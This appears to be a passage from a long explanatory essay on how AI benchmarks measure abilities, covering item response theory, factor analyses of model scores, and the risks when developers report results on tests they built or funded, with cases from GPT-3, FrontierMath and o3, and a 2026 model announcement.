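Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes this comparison precise. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item three numbers:

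P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. On a four-option question, c is 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success. If guessing is impossible and two models are one unit above and one unit below the item's difficulty, their chances are 95% and 5% when a = 3, but 62% and 38% when a = 0.5. With the lower value of a, the item is much less useful for telling which model is better.

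Researchers estimate these numbers together from a table of which models got which items right. Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* did this for six benchmarks, including GSM8K and HellaSwag, using a version without the guessing term. The calculation uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers, so a benchmark's name can't affect the estimates.

A single ability is often too few. A mathematics test might mix fluent calculation, conceptual reasoning and modelling, as Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, points out, and treating them as one can distort people's scores. The multidimensional version gives each test-taker several abilities and each item a separate weight for each of them. With two abilities and no guessing, the formula is:

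P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

The constant d sets how easy the item is. If θ₁ were planning ability and θ₂ were calculation ability, a problem with long sums would have a large a₂. A test made up of such problems would mostly measure calculation, even if it were called a reasoning test.

This formula adds the abilities, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, which makes little sense for problems like Weng's. Suppose both weights are 1, d is 0, and a model has a planning ability of 3 and a calculating ability of −3. The formula gives it a 50% chance of success. But if the model has to get through both stages, and its chance at each depends only on the matching ability, it succeeds 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 4.5% of the time. The product formula avoids this problem, but researchers need to know the stages before they can use it.

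### Sixteen benchmarks and two dimensions

In September 2026, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* applied the multidimensional version to the answers of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to test general reasoning, including MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, and the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The other ten were safety tests. The analysis was not given these categories, but its two main dimensions largely matched them. The same two dimensions appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch.

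Most of the benchmarks fell where their makers would have expected. Four were more complicated:

| Benchmark | Intended subject | What the answers showed |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | Much closer to general reasoning than to safety |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | Closer to general reasoning, with better reasoners scoring lower |
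| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | Most questions close to safety, but those about copyright much less so |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting attempts to get around safety training, without refusing harmless requests | Harmful prompts closer to safety, harmless ones closer to general reasoning |

One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence given. A low score may therefore come partly from poor reasoning. WMDP's odd result comes from its scoring, which treats refusing or failing to provide dangerous knowledge as the desired response.

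Other studies support two of these results. In Burnell and colleagues' much older set of models, BBQ also grouped with GSM8K and MATH. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed HarmBench separately and concluded that models' answers don't reflect a single tendency to refuse. Its estimates for the two main kinds of question correlated at 0.79, while its estimates for copyright questions correlated with those two at only 0.45 and 0.60.

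Mixed items also cause problems for simpler analyses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated one ability per benchmark for 134 models on eight benchmarks, then looked for patterns among the abilities. This method assumes that no item rewards two abilities. If a question about harm also rewarded truthfulness, the estimate would blend the two. BBQ seems to have this problem.

The dimension called "general reasoning" probably includes knowledge as well as reasoning, because MMLU-Pro and GPQA require a lot of specialist knowledge and WMDP is explicitly a test of knowledge. "General ability" might describe it better. Saying that BBQ measures reasoning then means only that models that do well on those other benchmarks tend to do well on BBQ too.

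Two dimensions are also too few to separate planning from calculation. Ai2's results can show that a safety test depends on general ability, but not whether the models that struggled with GSM-Symbolic lacked reasoning ability or arithmetic skill.

### Is general ability just size?

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, which makes it harder to find separate abilities in their scores. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, tried to fit a theory of human abilities, which separates abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, to the scores of 591 models. It didn't fit, so they settled on a statistical model with one general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

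Kearns suspected that this general factor was mostly a stand-in for the models' size. The method behind it, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus an error:

score = weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ + … + error

The error term gives the quirks of a single task, such as its phrasing or answer format, somewhere to go. A popular alternative, principal component analysis, has no such term, so those quirks end up in the estimates of ability. Kearns kept the error term and let each ability depend on the number of parameters:

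ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

Kearns also rescaled the scores to account for guessing and for the S-shaped curve of item response theory. Near the top of that curve, a gain of one point requires a larger rise in ability than in the middle. The table shows how much of the tasks' shared variance the two largest factors explained.

| Analysis of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | Largest factor | Second factor |
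|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Rescaled scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Rescaled scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion because it disappears when size is included. But the second row of the table shows that the factor had already split in two when Kearns rescaled the scores, and that including size then changed almost nothing. The factor's disappearance seems to be due to the rescaling.

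A link with size also doesn't prove that a factor is only size, since a real reasoning ability that improved in larger models would show the same link. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Something besides the number of parameters, perhaps the amount or quality of training, still made models good or bad at many tasks at once.

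Including size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. Kearns's model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than the principal-components method (1.16 against 1.47). But the difference in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task, "Temporal sequences", accounts for about 70% of it.

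The tasks within each factor are another reason to be careful with names. "Logical deduction" and "Formal fallacies" depended moderately on the second ability, but the tasks that depended on it most included spotting sarcasm and judging jokes made from altered names. The first ability covered both counting objects and recommending films. The number of abilities an analysis finds also depends partly on which other tests it includes. BIG-Bench Hard counted as one of the general reasoning benchmarks in Ai2's analysis, but Kearns found three sizeable factors within it.

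### Human tests with models as test-takers

When a model takes a test designed for people, its score is interpreted in a way that depends on how people's answers vary. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 validated human questionnaires to 50 language models. The questionnaires were designed to measure many different psychological traits, but a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. The traits that distinguish people may therefore not be the ones that distinguish models. The questionnaires did not test reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about reasoning scores.

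*Profiles of Mind* (2026) reached a different conclusion using tests of cognitive development, which included reasoning. It compared ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with humans and described the structure of their mental processes as "highly similar". Four models are far too few to show which abilities vary together. With four test-takers, two unrelated, normally distributed scores will have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 half the time. All four models also had perfect scores on the language tests, so those scores can't correlate with any others. The study is better evidence about which tasks are easy or hard for models than about how their abilities are organised.

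Comparing people and models item by item avoids some of this difficulty. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compared students with six chatbots on a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Differential item functioning means that two groups have different success rates on an item despite having the same overall ability. Testing companies normally use it to look for bias against a demographic group. Here, it can identify questions that make different demands on chatbots and students, and subject experts can then look for the reason.

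### Someone still has to choose the name

Researchers have to choose names like "reasoning" because the calculations don't produce them. Ai2's analysis produced Dimension 0 and Dimension 1, and the researchers chose names for them after looking at which questions belonged to each. The direction of each scale was also arbitrary. In the HarmBench results, for example, a lower value on Dimension 0 meant a safer model.

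Naming abilities after the analysis makes it easy to find an explanation that fits the results. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that dimensions found this way are a product of the analysis, which could not have shown them to be wrong. It instead fixed in advance which questions should go together, following the categories of MMLU's designers, and then tested that arrangement. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, also started with names, dividing mathematics into 35 abilities based on cognitive theory and knowledge of the subject.

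Researchers who choose the groups first can turn out to be wrong about them, but a good fit doesn't confirm the groups' names. The formulas would fit equally well if someone swapped the names "planning" and "calculating". To support a name, researchers need predictions that depend on its meaning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for this kind of approach. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and things people can observe.

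For an ability called planning, one such prediction is that scores should stay about the same when a computer does the arithmetic. Another is that scores should fall when a problem needs an extra step. Experiments like Długosz and colleagues' code prompts could test the first prediction, and factor analysis cannot replace them.

The estimates may also be less reliable than they look. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human data the standard methods were designed for. A human exam usually has many more test-takers than questions, while BenchMIRT had about 340 questions for every model. Models are also often closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them, largely because they were redundant. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so those 4,395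 models probably provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

### Labels inside the prompt

A label can also be part of the prompt, as when a question begins "Solve this puzzle" or "This is an exam question". The label might change a model's answer even though the problem is the same. General studies of rewording don't show whether these particular words matter. BenchDrift makes similar changes to tone and context, but moving the four books to an artist's studio also changes the story, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a label.

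A controlled experiment would present the same reasoning problems as a puzzle, an exam question and a test question, with every other word unchanged. It would also need two neutral labels, such as "question" and "item", because almost any rewording changes some answers. The difference in answers between "puzzle" and "exam" would be interesting only if it were clearly larger than the difference between the neutral labels.

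Some labels also contain information. "Puzzle" may suggest that a detail is there to mislead, which could help a model ignore the five small kiwis. The word "sleeping" helped children in a similar way with the question about cows. The researchers could check for this by including problems with and without irrelevant remarks. If "puzzle" raised accuracy only on those with remarks, it would be working as a hint about what the question meant.

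## When developers report results on tests they built themselves

An experiment on labels such as "puzzle" and "exam" requires choosing the problems, the wording and the scoring rule, and each choice can change the result. If the model's developer runs the experiment, readers have to consider whether it had a reason to prefer some choices over others.

A self-built test is a benchmark that an organisation designs or commissions and uses to support its own models or claims. OpenAI's arithmetic tests for GPT-3 are a useful early example because the company described them in detail and they drew pointed criticism almost immediately.

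### Ten arithmetic tests for GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued that larger models are better at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. They wanted tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data, so they wrote ten arithmetic tests and generated 2,000 random problems for each.

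Nine of the tests have one operation, written in words, as in "What is 98 plus 45?" The tenth combines two operations on one-digit numbers and uses symbols, as in "What is (2 * 4) * 6?" GPT-3 had to give the exact answer after seeing zero, one or 50 solved examples. The table shows its scores in per cent, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

| Test | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
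|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
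| One-digit composite | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

OpenAI's next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and less than a tenth of the problems on every other test.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. They searched its training data for the three-digit problems, written with symbols or with words, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which suggested that it was calculating its answers.

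The search is good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised most of its correct answers in three-digit addition, since 17 matches could account for only about 1% of the roughly 1,600 sums it got right. It is weaker evidence for two-digit addition, where GPT-3 had a perfect score, because Brown and colleagues report no search for those problems. Only 10,000 two-digit sums exist, and a large sample of the web could contain most of them. The forgotten carries are also ambiguous, because a model that had memorised one-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

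The 21.3% on composite problems is also hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues took it as a sign of "some robustness beyond just single operations". But a model that never fails at two-digit addition should be able to do most of the individual steps. It may have had trouble combining two steps without writing anything down, or with multiplication, which appears in over half the problems. The notation could also have lowered the score, because this is the only one of the ten tests that uses symbols and brackets.

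### Nostalgebraist's criticism

The blogger nostalgebraist, who also counted GPT-2's number tokens, responded in late May 2020 with a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". It describes the arithmetic tests and similar tasks as "insufficiently theorized, and thus hard to interpret". Even if GPT-3 was really calculating, nostalgebraist saw two ways it could be doing so:

- It had learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text.
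- It had a general ability to follow the rules of abstract systems, and used the examples to work out what "plus" meant.

A general rule-follower would need examples to show it what "plus" means, while a model that had learned only ordinary arithmetic wouldn't. But nostalgebraist thought general rule-following would be remarkable in a language model and doubted that OpenAI's researchers had it in mind. They probably meant the weaker claim that training teaches the model to add and the examples show it that adding is the current task.

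Someone who can add doesn't need 50 examples to recognize an addition task. As nostalgebraist pointed out, the fiftieth example could rule out only absurd possibilities, such as a kind of addition in which 52 means 37.

The scores partly fit this criticism. On two-digit addition, the first example raised accuracy by 22.7 points and the other 49 raised it by only 0.4. But on three-digit addition, the other 49 added about 15 points, and on five-digit addition they nearly tripled the score. The later examples evidently helped, though not necessarily by teaching GPT-3 what "plus" means. They may have made it more likely to continue the text with exact answers instead of plausible ones. The first example may also have helped partly by showing what form the answer should take.

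Brown and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations section that GPT-3 might be learning new tasks from the examples or merely recognising tasks from its training, and that this could vary by task.

The GPT-3 developers' word puzzles give better evidence of learning from examples. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word such as "succession" after a program inserted a random space or punctuation mark between its letters. It solved 8.3% of these puzzles with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. People rarely write words this way, so GPT-3's training data probably contained little text like this.

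### What would have separated the explanations

The most direct experiment would change what "plus" means. Suppose the examples follow the rule "add the numbers and write the total backwards", so that 48 plus 76 is 421. A model that can only do ordinary addition would keep answering 124, but one that can follow new rules would start to answer 421, and should do so more often as the examples make the rule clearer.

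The researchers would need to test several invented rules, some far from ordinary arithmetic, because a model that adds well might pick up a small change to addition without being able to follow rules in general. They could then plot accuracy against the number of examples for real and invented operations. If accuracy levelled off after one or two examples on real addition but kept rising on the invented rules, the examples would be serving different purposes in the two cases. Three years later, Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, testing newer models on addition in other bases.

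An easier check is to keep the rule and change the notation. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) did this in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, where they tested a later model from the GPT-3 family on 100 sums of each length, with three solved examples. The model did far worse when they put a comma or a space between the digits, even though the examples had the same separators. It improved greatly when the examples also showed each column's digit and carry.

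A model that applied a general rule for addition should have coped with the separators, so this suggests that the model had learned to add mainly in familiar notation. The evidence is limited, because the model wasn't the original GPT-3 and the separators also change how the tokenizer splits the numbers. In a footnote, Akyürek and Akyürek add that writing "+" instead of "plus" lowered accuracy on seven-digit sums. The symbols in OpenAI's composite test may therefore have made that test harder too.

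### The risks of building one's own test

An independent laboratory could have written the same ten tests and left the same question open. Other problems are more likely when a developer builds the test:

- The developer can adjust the items, the prompt or the answer format after seeing how its model does.
- The results may come with no outside baseline, such as scores from people, from other companies' models or from a trivial method.
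- The developer can publish the runs that went well and leave out the others.
- If the items stay private, nobody else can repeat the test or look for mistakes in it.
- The developer has a stake in the outcome, which may influence all of these choices even if nobody intends to mislead.

The composite problems show why baselines matter. On the arithmetic tests, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 only with their own smaller models. A program that always answered 0 would get about 9% of the composite problems right, mainly because multiplying anything by 0 gives 0. GPT-3 got 9.8% right without examples, so that score is no evidence that it could combine two operations.

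Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 results show little sign of selective reporting. The arithmetic problems used random numbers, which left little room to pick flattering ones, and the paper includes the scores below 10% on five-digit sums. It also reports that GPT-3 could almost never spell a word backwards. For a task in which GPT-3 used invented words in sentences, Brown and colleagues had only six examples but said they had left none out. Their appendix gives the prompts, but only one wording for each arithmetic test.

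A company can also benefit from publishing a test on which models do badly, if the test makes a rival's models look unreliable or counts against a whole approach in which competitors have invested more. Apple's GSM-Symbolic counted against language models in general, and the company never released the GSM-NoOp problems that produced its largest drops in accuracy. Readers have as much reason to ask how Apple chose its items as they do with OpenAI, though this isn't evidence of bad faith.

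### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known dispute over a commissioned test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and didn't publish the problems, to keep them out of models' training data. In December, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of them. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

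OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all except a held-out set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the statement, so the set can't have been used to check the December score.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* claims that most of them believed the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them, since its contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

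OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch ran its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* dates the results to April 18. The released model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch offered three possible reasons for the gap:

- OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, meaning the software and tools around the model.
- It may have let the model compute for longer on each problem.
- It may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

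The gap between o3's scores, 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290, is about four times its standard error, which is too large to be chance. The change of problems can't explain all of it either, if the larger set contained the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, and solving those same 45 would have given o3 15.5% on the larger set even if it had failed every added problem.

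The two models were also different. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a preview of o3, said the released model was "tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version used less computing power than the preview. OpenAI's own December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation separately tested the released o3 on its reasoning puzzles and found that it did significantly worse than the preview.

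These differences could explain the gap even if OpenAI didn't train on the problems, and Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But a developer with access to the solutions can still use the problems to choose between versions of a model or ways of running it, and the chosen version will then tend to score higher on those problems than on new ones.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people read too much into o3's 25% score, and notes that the smaller o3-mini scored 20%. It recounts that even Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who knew the test best, expected o3 to "crush the IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) because of its score.

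### Errors in private problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on June 12. The change log on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

If a third of the answers were wrong or meaningless, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Such errors usually lower scores, so they don't help explain why OpenAI reported a higher score for o3 than Epoch did. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

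The errors lasted for about a year and a half after the o3 announcement. Anyone can look for mistakes in GSM8K because its problems are public, but only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems are. Keeping the rest private protects them from ending up in training data, but it also means fewer people can spot wrong answers.

### Reporting the best of many runs

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to raise a score. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, a few companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The Arena isn't a reasoning test and Meta didn't build it, but a company can do the same thing with its own test without outsiders knowing.

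The effect can be large even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each of 27 variants has an 80% chance of solving any problem on a 100-problem test. If their errors are independent, the best variant will score about 88% on average, so choosing it adds about eight points with no improvement in ability. Real variants of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the gain smaller.

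Llama 4 also led to a dispute over which version of the model produced its published scores. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version instead of the one it released. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### The scores for GPT-6 Astra

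Forlini mainly examines OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the web page and found that several scores had changed within hours. The table shows the results for FrontierMath's hardest tier. The figures in brackets are the numbers of problems solved, assuming that the test used the tier's 41 private problems. This assumption fits every percentage.

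| Model | First archived copy | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.8% (36) | 78% (32) | 83% (34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83% (34) | 80.5% (33) | 83% (34) |

Fable's score dropped by nearly ten points because it solved four fewer problems. On a test this small, minor edits can change how convincing Astra's lead looks. Fisher's exact test, which here treats the two models' answers as independent, gives p = 0.20 for the first version, p = 0.01 for the second and p = 0.06 for the third. At the common threshold of 0.05, the lead is significant only in the second version.

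OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so some changes may have originated outside OpenAI. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI; for example, Fable 5.1's score on a test of health questions rose from 56.6% to 58.1%.

The setup also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI reported a score of 98.6% for Astra in the draft it sent to journalists and 99.99% on the published page. When the foundation ran the test itself, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (another word for a scaffold) and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Both results are correct, and 63% was still higher than any other publicly released model had scored. But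 a reader who saw only the 99.99% would not know that more than a third of it depended on the harness.

OpenAI did note on its page that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much reasoning the model may do. The label is honest, but picking the best of several results creates the same upward bias. OpenAI gave outsiders less information about its internal test of how often Astra makes things up. The page first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the technical documentation didn't even give the number of test items.

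OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but this is unlikely to explain most of Astra's 97.6%, because Fable 5.1 solved 34 of the 41 problems without it. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 also leave little doubt that leading models can do research mathematics. However, the shifting numbers make it uncertain how far one leading model is ahead of another.

### Why developers build tests anyway

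Developers are often the first to see how a new model fails because they can use it before anyone else. In May 2020, only OpenAI could have tested GPT-3's arithmetic, and a rule against self-built tests would have left the public with less information. The GSM8K benchmark also came from OpenAI, and other researchers have relied on it since.

Hard problems are also expensive. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. The agreement let Epoch test any company's models and publish the results, and in April 2025 it published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI had announced.

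Some developers also publish tests that their own models don't lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam. IBM included two of its Granite models in the BenchDrift study, and one of them had the lowest worst-case score of the eight models on GSM8K.

The choice of items can favour a model by accident, so a rival's lead doesn't prove that the test was neutral. Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's starting questions using the failures of five earlier models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to fail on the same questions, this procedure would have collected more of the weak points of Google's and Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's.

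### Remedies

Fixing the prompt in advance prevents a developer from trying many wordings and reporting the best. Epoch now publishes its FrontierMath prompt and code. Each model may use up to a million tokens and run Python programs, and it must submit its answer as a Python function that finishes within 30 seconds. A company that runs the problems with its own setup can still use a different prompt, and fixing the prompt doesn't remove the effects of answer format.

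Giving the same problems in several formats would reveal some of these effects. OpenAI could have given GPT-3 the one-operation sums in symbols as well as in words, which would have shown whether the notation hurt the model's score on the composite problems. The developer would have to report the results for every format, or an average defined in advance. Otherwise it could report only the best result, and each added format would give it another chance at a high score by luck.

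Held-out problems guard against memorised solutions, but a small set can detect only a large advantage. If a model solves about 80% of problems, the difference between its scores on 50 held-out problems and on 250 others has a margin of error of about ±12 points. The held-out problems might also be harder or easier than the others. Epoch could allow for that by checking whether OpenAI's models have a larger gap between the two sets than other companies' models do.

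Transcripts of a model's full answers let outsiders see whether it made a mathematical mistake or broke a formatting rule. If the developer releases every transcript, outsiders can also see how many attempts the model had. Epoch recommends its transcripts for the public problems as the best way to understand its settings. Publishing transcripts for the private problems would reveal the problems themselves. An outside auditor could read those transcripts under a confidentiality agreement without making the problems public, and might also have found the faulty answers sooner.

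Tests run by outside evaluators address the most risks at once, because the evaluator has less reason to favour the model and can test every company's models with the same setup. Such tests revealed the gap between the two versions of o3 and the effect of Astra's harness. To check an announced score, though, the evaluator needs the model version and settings that the company used. Epoch could test only the public version of o3. Its 10% was therefore a better guide for customers than OpenAI's 25%, but it couldn't show whether the 25% was accurate for the model OpenAI tested in December.

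Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested a simpler rule to Forlini. When a company revises a published score, it should report what changed about the test. For Fable 5.1, OpenAI would have had to explain why the number of solved problems went from 36 to 32 and then to 34.
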